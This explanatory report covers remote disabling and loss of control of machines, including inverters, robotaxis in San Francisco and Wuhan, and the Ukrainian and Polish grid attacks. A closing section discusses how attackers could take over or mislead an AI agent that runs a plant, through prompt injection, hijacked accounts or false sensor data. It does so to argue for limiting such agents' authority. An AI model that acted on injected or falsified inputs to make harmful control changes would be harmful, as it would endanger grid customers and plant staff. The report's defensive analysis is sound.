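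In November 2024, some owners of Deye solar inverters, which turn the current from solar panels into the kind that homes use, found them switched off, with a message that the inverter was not allowed in that location. Commercial restrictions seem to have been the cause. Deye, a Chinese maker, had an agreement under which the American company Sol-Ark sold its equipment in the United States. The affected owners, there and in other countries, had bought Deye-branded inverters through other channels. Deye attributed the shutdowns to an automatic authorisation check and denied that anyone had intervened manually. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the incident had led to a dispute between the two companies, but could not determine how many inverters had been switched off.

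The evidence of intent is weakest for the Porsches that stopped in Russia. In late November 2025, hundreds of owners reported that their cars would not start. Rolf, a large Russian dealer group, linked the problem to a satellite alarm that immobilises the car when the alarm loses its connection. Some owners got their cars going by resetting or disconnecting the alarm unit. A Rolf representative suggested that somebody might have disabled the cars deliberately, but offered no proof. A fault, jamming or a lapsed service could also have immobilised them, because the alarm treated a missing signal as a possible theft. Porsche had stopped delivering cars to Russia in 2022, so these owners also depended on a service in a market the company had largely left.

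### When the maker closes its servers

A maker can also disable a machine by going out of business. Embodied, a Californian company, sold Moxie, an $800 robot that talked with children and helped them practise social skills. Moxie needed a language model running in the cloud to hold a conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that a funding round had failed and it would close, so Moxie would soon stop working. Parents had to explain this to children who saw the robot as a friend.

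Embodied could no longer pay for the servers Moxie relied on, although the robot's motors and sensors still worked and nobody had attacked it or wanted to turn it off. The company then released an update that let owners connect Moxie to their own server, using software called OpenMoxie. This kept some robots useful, though the owners had to set up the server and provide access to a language model. A company has to release such an update before it shuts down, since afterwards there may be nobody left to sign and send it.

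### Why allow remote disabling at all?

Theft is the strongest practical reason to let makers switch off machines remotely. According to OKdiario, General Motors says its OnStar service can stop a stolen vehicle from restarting, or slow it to idle speed while leaving the steering and brakes working. Fleet managers can also immobilise their own vehicles. The Melitopol dealer would surely have been worse off without a remote lock.

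An urgent safety defect is another reason. If a maker discovers that a certain battery can catch fire while charging, limiting charging remotely that evening may prevent fires that would occur before mechanics could inspect every bus. A remote limit that keeps the bus running at lower power would often be enough, and is much easier to justify than a complete stop.

The same function works just as well for purposes the owner would never accept. For example, a government could force a maker to stop machines abroad. The Danish agency names China's 2017 intelligence law as one factor that Movia could weigh when deciding whether a supplier is high-risk. Lim argues that the threat of a shutdown might be enough to put pressure on a country. Such coercion is probably unlikely in peacetime because it would damage the maker's sales everywhere, but a government at war may not care about losing bus exports.

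A mistake can have the same effect. A maker might mark the wrong serial numbers as stolen, or an automatic check might flag a lawful owner as a smuggler. An attacker could also steal the key a maker uses to sign its commands and stop every machine that accepts that key.

It seems reasonable for owners to have a remote lock that they choose and control, as fleet managers do. A maker's permanent power to stop a whole bus fleet is much harder to defend, because dealing with one stolen bus doesn't require the ability to stop 262. Blocking a restart is safer than stopping a moving vehicle, but it would still be serious if every bus in a depot failed to start on the morning of an evacuation.

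### Local control and slower updates

An operator needs a way to run the machine without the maker's permission. This could be a disconnected mode that the operator activates at the depot with a physical key, since a switch that anyone could use would also help thieves. The operator should also test this mode for weeks, because software may work at first and then stop after some time without reaching a server.

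Ruter is developing firewalls and a way to delay signals to its buses, so that it can inspect updates before they arrive. Inspecting updates is harder than delaying them because, as Breivik and Tjomsland explain, the maker controls and encrypts them and treats their contents as its intellectual property. An operator may therefore know that an update has arrived without knowing what it does. Installing the update on one bus first and waiting a week would catch an update that immediately breaks something, but not a lock set to trigger at a later date or a particular location, like the ones the hackers described on the Newag trains.

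Singapore goes further by having authorised staff update its electric buses at the depot over a wired connection, and only after the transport authority has verified the change, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Maintenance performance optimisation and control deactivations of electric public bus fleets*. Bus makers have assured the authority that they cannot send commands to the buses remotely, and the authority plans independent tests to check this. Updating this way is slower, but that matters less for buses that return to a depot every night than for cars that rarely visit a workshop.

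### Contracts and a mixture of suppliers

EY recommended that Movia put security requirements into existing contracts as well as new ones. Movia plans to require documented security work from suppliers, more openness about remote access and updates, quick incident reports, and the option to restrict or disconnect functions, for example by removing the SIM card. These terms are most useful if operators agree on them before buying the buses. Movia's contracts last up to 14 years, and it can't demand that operators replace their buses partway through.

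A contract lets an operator claim damages if the maker breaks it, but it can't get a disabled bus running again, and it has little force against a foreign government or a bankrupt company. If a machine depends on the maker's servers, the buyer could also ask the maker to deposit the server software with a third party, who would release it if the company closed.

Buying from several makers limits how much one of them can switch off. Suppose each maker has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of stopping its whole fleet, for any reason. A city that buys from only one maker then has a 1 per cent chance of losing every bus. If it buys half its buses from each of two makers, and their failures are independent,

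P(all buses stop) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

P(half the buses stop) = 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02

Splitting the fleet between two makers leaves the expected number of lost buses the same, but the chance of losing all of them falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The improvement is much smaller if both makers are under the same government or use the same modem. That is a good reason for Norway's proposed guidance to count countries as well as makers, although buses from different countries could still share a component.

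### The US rule on connected vehicles

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to keep technology from companies linked to China or Russia out of connected cars. The rule took effect on 17 March 2025 and covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, as well as the software for automated driving.

| What the rule bans | When the ban starts |
|---|---|
| Connection and automated-driving software linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
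| New connected cars from makers under Chinese or Russian control, even if built in the US | Model year 2027 |
| Connection hardware linked to China or Russia | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

On this timetable, the software ban already applies, because 2027 models went on sale during 2026. The hardware ban is more than two years away. The rule exempts software finished before 17 March 2026, as long as no company linked to China or Russia maintains or changes it afterwards. Companies can also apply for permission to make a sale that the rule would otherwise prohibit.

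The rule would not have applied to Ruter's Yutong bus, because it excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The Commerce Department said it would deal with trucks and buses separately, but Reuters reported in February 2026 that the government had paused a measure against Chinese electric trucks and buses before a summit with China.

For the cars it covers, the rule reduces the risk that a Chinese or Russian company could be forced to switch them off. It is a blunt measure because it removes suppliers without requiring evidence that any of them has misused its access. It does not change the remote powers of American, European and other permitted makers, so an American driver gains no new right to keep a car running if its maker decides to disable it.

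## Robotaxis that stopped in traffic: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

An operator can lose control of a fleet even without an attack or a shutdown by the manufacturer, which Yutong could in theory impose on its buses. In December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, blocked junctions in San Francisco during a power cut. In March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu halted on roads in Wuhan. The San Francisco case is much better documented. The cars there stopped because, as a precaution, they asked a person before doing something uncertain.

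### How a driverless car asks for help

When a robotaxi's software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a request to remote assistance staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff give advice on request rather than watching the cars continuously, and the car's software can accept or reject the advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. This works only as long as few cars request help at once.

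Waymo's remote staff can't steer a car around an obstacle. Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but they had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on questions to seven American companies, found that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. None of the seven companies would say how often their staff step in.

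The companies all told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His report casts doubt on this with a case from the National Transportation Safety Board. A remote assistant gave a Waymo incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

A car that gets no answer from remote staff may respond differently depending on the reason. Several companies told Markey that they often design their cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road, if they can't communicate with staff in time. But a car may have a working connection and be waiting its turn for help. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars wait until somebody answers.

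### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that they could go. So many requests came in that evening that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited at the junctions, adding to the congestion.

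*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and draws on fire department and 911 dispatch records. The table combines these records with Waymo's filing.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Traffic lights begin to fail |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo to make room for more crews |
| About 3:00 pm | Dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services |
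| About 5:00 pm | Requests from the cars rise well above their usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area around another fire |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about a Waymo blocking the way to that fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak |

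Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours. That may be true of the fleet as a whole, but emergency services had problems well before five o'clock. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told a public hearing on 2 March 2026 that the problems began "almost immediately."

Waymo said it did not suspend service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself.

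### What the reported figures count

Waymo first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both misreported this as more than 1,500 robotaxis. Only 829 Waymos entered the area during those hours, so they averaged almost two long stops each.

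The number doesn't measure blocked junctions either. Waymo points out that it includes waits in ordinary traffic, and that nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing the stop. The company keeps its regular stoppage data confidential, so outsiders can't subtract the stops of a normal Saturday. The city's records allow a rougher comparison. They list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. City staff were busy with the emergency, so they probably recorded only some of the incidents.

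The figure of about 60 cars moved by hand is well supported. Waymo said that more than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the city inferred from this that people had retrieved at most 64. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that police or firefighters had moved two more. The city's records show at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved a car. Some of the retrieved cars were parked where they did not obstruct traffic.

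Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city says most of that call was spent on hold, though news reports often say all of it was.

### Why the staff fell behind

Suppose λ requests arrive every minute and each one takes a member of staff t minutes. The number of staff needed to keep up is

n = λ × t

If a company receives 6 requests a minute and each takes a person 2 minutes (both figures are invented), it needs 6 × 2 = 12 people. At ten times the load, it needs 60 × 2 = 120. Both numbers should be somewhat higher, because requests tend to arrive in bunches.

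If the company has 20 people on duty, it copes easily on a normal day. They can answer 10 requests a minute, so when 60 arrive, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait

500 / 10 = 50 minutes

The queue also takes a long time to clear. Once the load returns to normal, 6 new requests still arrive every minute, which leaves the staff only 4 answers a minute for the backlog:

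500 / (10 − 6) = 125 minutes

A real queue would grow more slowly, since a waiting car would not need to send another request. Staff could also deal with the most urgent cars first. But slow recovery may help explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars returning to the depot also still had to cross dark junctions.

At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's legislature, objected to relying on staff in the Philippines during a local emergency. Waymo answered that their location had made no difference. The company is probably right, at least about delay. It gives the typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad, and the extra tenth of a second matters little when a car has already been waiting for several minutes.

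### What Waymo changed

Waymo prepared for the next power cut mainly by reducing its cars' requests for remote help, rather than by hiring more people to answer them. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which makes cars there more likely to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance." The company also gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

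This is a better remedy than extra staff because it keeps working as the fleet grows. The fleet had more than 4,000 cars by 2026, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site summarising a Fast Company investigation. The drawback is that Waymo has relaxed a safety check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without it, but they may include crossings that staff had confirmed.

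The new system also handles only dark traffic lights. An earthquake could close roads, start fires and fill junctions with people on foot, and the cars might send staff queries about all of these at once. Waymo told the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added. It also declined to commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software.

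### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In Wuhan, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on a Tuesday evening. This commonly reported figure comes from a traffic police officer in a video, not from Baidu (Reuters, 2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and traffic officers and company staff went out to the cars.

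The cars stopped without pulling over, some of them in the middle lane of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. They could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. One passenger took 30 minutes to reach customer support (ForkLog, *Apollo Go robotaxi malfunction leads to road accidents*).

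Police suspected a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation. Video clips appeared to show a collision, but police reported no injuries.

In San Francisco, each car got into difficulty at a junction and then waited for an answer. In Wuhan, many cars stopped at about the same time in different places, including on elevated roads without traffic lights or junctions. They probably lost something they all shared, such as a server or a network connection, or received the same faulty data. The "system failure" in the police statement could refer to any of these.

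The Chinese government responded within weeks by suspending new licences for level-four vehicles, which drive themselves without human help under set conditions, and telling local governments to tighten their safety reviews (Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026)). Companies could not expand their fleets or start new test projects. The suspension also applied to Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, although the cars that had stopped were Baidu's.

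### When stopping is the dangerous choice

A car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road can cause a crash, much as the Jeep became dangerous when it slowed to a crawl on the highway. The passenger has to choose between staying in a car that someone may hit and walking across moving traffic. Engineers often treat stopping as the safe response to a fault, which makes sense for a delivery robot on a pavement or a car that has lost sight of the road ahead.

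A stopped car can also harm people far from it. The patient waiting for the delayed ambulance in San Francisco may not have been near any Waymo that evening.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped Waymos were blocking others, so staff may have to release cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car as a separate problem. Photographs made the gridlock look somewhat worse than it was, because some of the cars pictured at the roadside had parked there on Waymo's instructions, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Released a Revealing Postmortem on Its San Francisco Blackout Meltdown*.

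A robotaxi therefore needs a way to get out of traffic without help. For example, a car that has waited a minute at a junction where the traffic lights are out could turn into a side street and park. This won't always work, because a car whose computer has failed may not be able to move, and in gridlock there may be nowhere to go.

### What an attacker could gain

The published accounts of both stoppages describe faults, not attacks, but they show that someone could disable part of a fleet without being able to send valid commands to its cars.

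An attacker might block the link between the cars and the staff. Bitsikas and colleagues have shown that a false base station can degrade an ordinary Tesla's connection, although they didn't test robotaxis. Such a radio attack affects only nearby cars, which may well pull over safely. An attack on the company's servers or its assistance centre could reach cars across a city, and the result might resemble the shared failure in Wuhan.

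An attacker could also provoke more requests than the staff can answer, without attacking the link. Confusing one car is easy, but overloading a company's staff takes hundreds of confused cars at about the same time. A few people with misleading signs could hardly cause that, though someone able to switch off a city's traffic lights might. The risk also complicates the sensible rule that text in the scene, such as a road sign, may make a car more cautious but never less. Stopping to request help is cautious, but in San Francisco the trouble came from many cars doing it together.

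A more direct danger is that a car that sometimes follows wrong advice from honest staff, as in the school bus case, might also follow an intruder who had taken over a staff member's account. Tesla's remote driving is more useful than Waymo's advice for clearing a blocked lane, but it would give such an intruder more control over the car.

### Emergency access and orders to clear an area

California has since adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to give the crews access to a manual override so they can move a car themselves, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* reports that the emergency provisions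 have applied since 1 July 2026.

Local emergency officials can also send companies an electronic order to clear an area. A company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave and stay out. The deadline applies only to that instruction, so a car stuck in gridlock could still be there much later. Such an order would still have been a great improvement in San Francisco, where a dispatcher was on hold 21 minutes after the city's first message about the fire near Grant Avenue.

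Of these requirements, the manual override is probably the most valuable in a large emergency, because it doesn't depend on the company having enough staff. But it takes firefighters away from fighting fires when they have to move taxis. Carroll complained about this drawback at the hearing, when she said the city had become "default roadside assistance" for Waymo.

The power to clear an area creates a new command that reaches every robotaxi company at once. A forged order could empty a district of robotaxis or send them all towards the same few exits. Companies therefore have to check, within the two minutes, that an order comes from an official entitled to give it.

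The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet or where the fleet operates if public safety requires it. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and companies must report cars that become immobilised. San Francisco had asked the California Public Utilities Commission for more, including emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, deals instead with permits, exemptions and airports. The commission cannot vote on it before 8 October 2026, and the wider proceeding remains open.

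## Power operators locked out: Ukraine 2015 and Poland 2025

Power companies in Ukraine and Poland have lost control of their equipment to attackers, whereas no attacker is known to have caused the robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and stopped a turbine at a heat plant, but customers did not lose electricity or heat.

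Engineers distinguish between loss of view, when the operator can't see what a plant is doing, and loss of control, when the operator can't command it. The Ukrainian staff at first lost only control, and could watch on their screens as attackers switched off the power. In Poland, the grid operators lost both view and control of the wind and solar farms.

### How the attackers switched off the power in Ukraine

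Regional power companies distribute electricity through substations, which change its voltage. Substations contain breakers, which are large switches that connect or disconnect a line. Control-room staff can open and close many of these breakers remotely.

The attackers probably had access to the companies' networks for more than six months before they used it against the grid, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). SANS is a security training organisation, and E-ISAC shares information on threats among North American electricity companies. First, employees opened emailed documents that installed a malicious program called BlackEnergy 3. The attackers then stole logins and used them to move from the office network to the control network through the companies' remote-work connections, which apparently didn't require a second login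 step.

In the second stage, the attackers opened the breakers in two ways, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems. In most cases they took over the control-room computers with remote-access tools that were already installed. The staff's keyboards and mice stopped working, but they could still see what the attackers were doing. In other cases the attackers ran the companies' control software on a remote computer and sent commands directly to the server. Either way, the breakers received genuine commands, as the cars did when researchers went through Kia's and Subaru's servers.

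The attackers struck three companies within 30 minutes of each other. One of them, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, starting at about 3:35 pm. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 substations across all three companies and say the true number is probably higher. Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30, so the total must be higher than 27, and ICS-CERT's figure of over 50 is more plausible.

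A US team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but couldn't examine the technical evidence itself, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the public version of the alert. The team was less sure than SANS and E-ISAC about BlackEnergy's role. All three companies reported BlackEnergy infections, but the team couldn't confirm that the program was linked to the outage. The team, SANS and E-ISAC agree that attackers caused the outage by operating the control systems, and used malicious software to gain access or delay repairs.

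### Power back, remote control still missing

The companies switched to manual operation, in which staff work the breakers at the substations. The companies had no plan for an attack of this kind, but ICS-CERT credits their experience of running the grid by hand for the quick recovery.

The attackers had tried to make recovery as slow as possible. They changed passwords on important systems and erased files on control-room computers and servers. At one company, they scheduled a power cut for the main data centre several hours ahead. At another, they disabled an internal telephone server, which cut off contact with regional offices and substations. Without that contact, it is much harder to coordinate people working by hand. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, so customers couldn't report outages or get information.

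The attackers did the most lasting damage to the substations' converters, which translate messages from the control room's network into the older serial signals that substation equipment uses. They overwrote the converters' built-in software, a step SANS and E-ISAC call "blowing the bridges". Even with new computers and passwords, operators couldn't command a substation from the control room if its converter no longer worked.

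Neither the power companies nor the manufacturer could repair the converters, so the companies had to replace them. Until then, staff could restore a neighbourhood's electricity by closing a breaker by hand, but the next change at that substation also required someone on site. All three companies were still running their grids under constraints when ICS-CERT updated its alert on 7 March 2016, about ten weeks after the attack. Both the converters and the wiped computers may have contributed to those constraints.

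SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack's effect on Ukraine's power system as low because it affected a small share of consumers for a few hours. The power companies had more reason to worry, since another attack or a winter storm could have come while they had limited remote control.

### Thirty Polish farms without a working link

A Polish wind or solar farm connects to the grid through a substation that normally has no staff. A computer there called a remote terminal unit sends readings to the regional grid operator and passes the operator's commands to the equipment. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes how attackers disabled this link at 30 or more farms.

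Every affected farm had a device that served as its firewall and let staff log in remotely. The device was exposed to the internet and didn't require a second login step. The attackers reset these devices afterwards and erased most of the evidence, so CERT Polska couldn't establish exactly how they got in. Some of the devices had had known security flaws, in some cases for long periods. Energy companies also often reuse a password at several sites, so one stolen login may have given the attackers access to more than one farm.

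Inside, the attackers found equipment that still had its factory passwords. They corrupted the software of most of the remote terminal units, making them restart repeatedly, and deleted the files on others. Some units could have checked whether new software was genuine, but nobody had switched the check on. At every farm the attackers also reset the serial converters and gave them unusable network addresses. They wiped some of the computers that display a substation's condition and, in two cases, disabled protection relays, which detect an electrical fault and disconnect the affected part.

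The attack was at least partly automated, and the automation was fairly crude. If it failed on one device, it skipped the rest in that part of the network. Display computers survived if their factory administrator password had been changed, because the attackers couldn't get in.

The grid operators could no longer monitor these farms or control them remotely. The farms kept generating because the damaged units only carried information to and from the grid operator, and a turbine's own controls keep it turning without outside messages. To stop the electricity, the attackers would have had to interfere with the turbines, the breakers or the solar inverters (which some makers can switch off remotely). CERT Polska warns that the attackers' level of access created a risk of such a stoppage, but adds that losing all 30 farms wouldn't have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

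### Two heat plants

The same day, attackers tried to erase data at a large combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Intruders had been active in its network from March to July and again late in the year, though CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same group was responsible both times. The attackers used accounts with broad privileges to distribute a program that overwrites files.

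Security software stopped the attack after detecting changes to decoy files it had placed on the computers. By then the malicious program had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly modified version later that day, which also failed, but they overwrote parts of some server disks by another method. They also attacked a manufacturing company, apparently because it was an easy target. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote much of the file-erasing script used there. The script skipped parts of each file to save time but was slower than overwriting the whole file.

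The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats homes for about 50,000 people. At about 7 am on 29 December, its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water stopped. The plant was undergoing maintenance, so its managers blamed a contractor and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks that day and decided to investigate. It published the results in August 2026 in *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

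The attackers had come in from a wind farm. Its mobile router was connected to a private mobile network that the regional grid operator used to reach remote equipment. The network was closed to the public internet, but it let any device on it contact any other, as Sprint's network had done with the Jeeps. The attackers used the network to find a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password, then went through that controller into the plant's own network. CERT Polska believes nobody had used this route in a real attack before, and says the same weak setting was common in Poland.

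The attackers had been studying the plant for 11 days. On the morning of the attack, they stopped the controllers that ran the turbine and the water treatment, then set new passwords that locked out the staff. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, the staff began restoring the controllers to factory settings and loading backup copies of their programs. The outage was short. This repair erased the controllers' logs and made the later investigation harder, but restoring a heat plant in freezing weather was surely the right priority.

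The Polish government's statement in January (2026) that there was no blackout "or other negative consequences" was true for customers but not for the smaller plant. Some other accounts overstate the threat. *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) refers to a plot to cut power to 500,000 people, but CERT Polska's similar figure is for customers who get heat from the large plant. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, a senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout. This is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's finding that the grid would have stayed stable even if it had lost all the farms, though he may have had information that investigators didn't publish.

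### Who was responsible

Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services soon after the 2015 attack. SANS and E-ISAC deliberately didn't name anyone. The US government formally attributed the attack to Russian state hackers in July 2021, according to an update to CISA's alert.

Investigators disagreed more openly about Poland. In January 2026, the security company ESET concluded that the attacker was Sandworm, a group with ties to Russian intelligence that experts also blame for the Ukrainian outage (Miller, 2026, *Russian government hackers blamed for major recent cyberattack on Polish energy grid*). A week later, CERT Polska pointed to a different group, Static Tundra, also called Berserk Bear. The Hacker News (2026) notes that analysts link this group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, and that ESET and the security company Dragos had only moderate confidence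 in their own conclusion.

The two sides relied on different evidence. CERT Polska traced the hijacked servers and routers the attackers used and found that they largely matched Static Tundra's known equipment. It also compared the file-erasing program with Sandworm's earlier tools, but found the resemblance too general to identify the author. The matching equipment is probably stronger evidence, because one group can easily imitate another's methods. CERT Polska still couldn't rule out that Sandworm took part. This was also the first destructive attack that anyone had publicly attributed to Static Tundra, so the group's past behaviour gave some reason to doubt the attribution.

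SC Media UK's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* reports that in July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed FSB Centre 16 for the attack. The Record notes that CERT Polska's August analysis didn't attribute the attack on the smaller heat plant to anyone. The same attackers were very likely responsible, since the intruders came in through one of the compromised wind farms and sabotaged the converters in the same way.

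### What limited the damage

| Target | What the attackers achieved | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian power companies | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours | Staff who could run the grid by hand |
| Polish wind and solar farms | Grid operators lost view and remote control | Generation that didn't depend on the damaged link |
| Large Polish heat plant | Damaged data on some computers and servers | Security software that stopped the file-erasing program |
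| Smaller Polish heat plant | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | Staff on site with backups of the controllers' programs |

Manual operation was decisive in Ukraine because the attackers had already opened the breakers, and somebody had to close them. Electricity from the Polish farms kept flowing without intervention, at least partly because of what the attackers chose to do. If they had opened the farms' breakers before destroying the link, the grid operators would have needed people on site there too.

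Automatic protection was a less complete defence. A protection relay works without orders from the control room, so it can still disconnect a short circuit when the operator has lost view and control. But in two cases the attackers reached the relays through the same network as the other equipment. An electrical fault at one of those sites could have done serious damage if it had happened before the repair. A relay that nobody can reprogram remotely is safer, but engineers have to visit it to change its settings.

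Spare equipment mainly affected how long the companies took to regain remote control. A company that keeps a few spare converters can replace one or two in a day, but the usual stock, meant for occasional breakdowns, is too small if attackers destroy the same device at dozens of substations. The Polish attackers mostly reset the converters instead of destroying them, so staff could presumably configure them again. At the smaller heat plant, backups were enough to restore the controllers for the turbine and the water treatment. The attackers damaged the controller through which they had entered so badly that it no longer started, even after a factory reset.

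### If an AI agent ran the plant

People ran the control rooms in Ukraine and restarted the turbine in Poland. In the same month as the Polish attacks, nine government agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US cyber security agency, and operational technology means the computers that control physical processes.

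Most of the uses the agencies describe are modest. Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble or advise the staff, while language models typically handle business tasks with data exported from the plant. The guidance also covers AI agents, though an agent that runs the plant would go well beyond these uses. One risk the guidance lists is dependency, because staff who rely too much on AI may overlook a danger that the AI missed and may lose the skills to operate equipment by hand.

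The number of staff matters as well as their skill. Suppose attackers open the breakers at N substations, each visit takes h hours including the drive, and the company has c crews who know the work. Restoring them all takes about

T = N × h / c

With 30 substations, one hour per visit and ten crews, visiting them all takes 30 × 1 / 10 = 3 hours. If the company has cut its crews to three because an AI agent handles normal operation, it takes 10 hours. Only the number of substations comes from Kyivoblenergo, and the other figures are invented. A company would look equally efficient with three crews or ten until it needed them. ICS-CERT made a similar point in 2016, warning that American infrastructure generally relied more on automation than Ukraine's and so needed a thorough plan for such an attack.

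An AI agent couldn't have replaced the crews, because its commands would have gone through the same broken converters. At the Polish heat plant, the new passwords would have locked it out along with the staff. It would also have been unable to monitor the plant once sensor data stopped arriving, whereas a person can walk over and read a gauge. Attackers who controlled the data could do more damage by feeding the agent false readings that led it to make harmful changes itself.

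An agent with authority over the breakers would give attackers another way in. They could take over its account, as they took over the control-room computers in Ukraine, or mislead the model. CISA and its partners mention prompt injection and warn that attackers can manipulate AI systems to get around safety measures. They also note that recovery takes longer when it is hard to understand why a model did something. Staff at the smaller heat plant could restore its controllers without knowing that an attack had caused the stoppage, because they had a known-good program to load. If an AI agent had been adjusting the plant for months, they might not know which settings to return to.

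AI could also have helped defend against these attacks. The intruders spent 11 days in the smaller heat plant's network, scanning for equipment and trying passwords, and software that detects unusual behaviour might well have noticed them. In Ukraine, the attackers at one company created new accounts weeks before the outage, which ICS-CERT says monitoring would have revealed. A system that only watches and warns doesn't need control of the turbine, and the plant can keep running if attackers disable the system. Its main drawback is false alarms, which the agencies warn can distract staff and lead to further mistakes.

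Using AI to monitor a plant is therefore much easier to justify than letting it replace the people who can run the plant. To address dependency on AI, the agencies refer companies to their advice on educating staff. Education alone is unlikely to be enough, because people forget procedures they never carry out. ICS-CERT recommended exercises in which staff assume that the control system is actively working against them. A company with an AI agent could run the same exercise with the agent switched off, and then with the agent giving wrong orders. It could also restrict the agent to one part of the grid, as SANS and E-ISAC suggest for each control-room computer, so that an intruder who took over the agent couldn't open every breaker.

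## How machines differ from cloud-hosted models in security

A cloud-hosted model stays on servers that its provider controls, and users reach it over the internet. A robot, a car or a substation controller sits on someone else's premises, often for ten years or more. The table compares the two on six points and gives the main exception to each.

| Point | Machine in use | Cloud-hosted model | Main exception |
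|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hardware and model file | The owner, or a thief | The provider | Anyone can download an open model |
| How soon a fix reaches every copy | Weeks to years | Often within a day | Some companies leave their servers unrepaired for months |
| What switching off does | May create a new hazard | Ends the service | Robots that depend on the service stop too |
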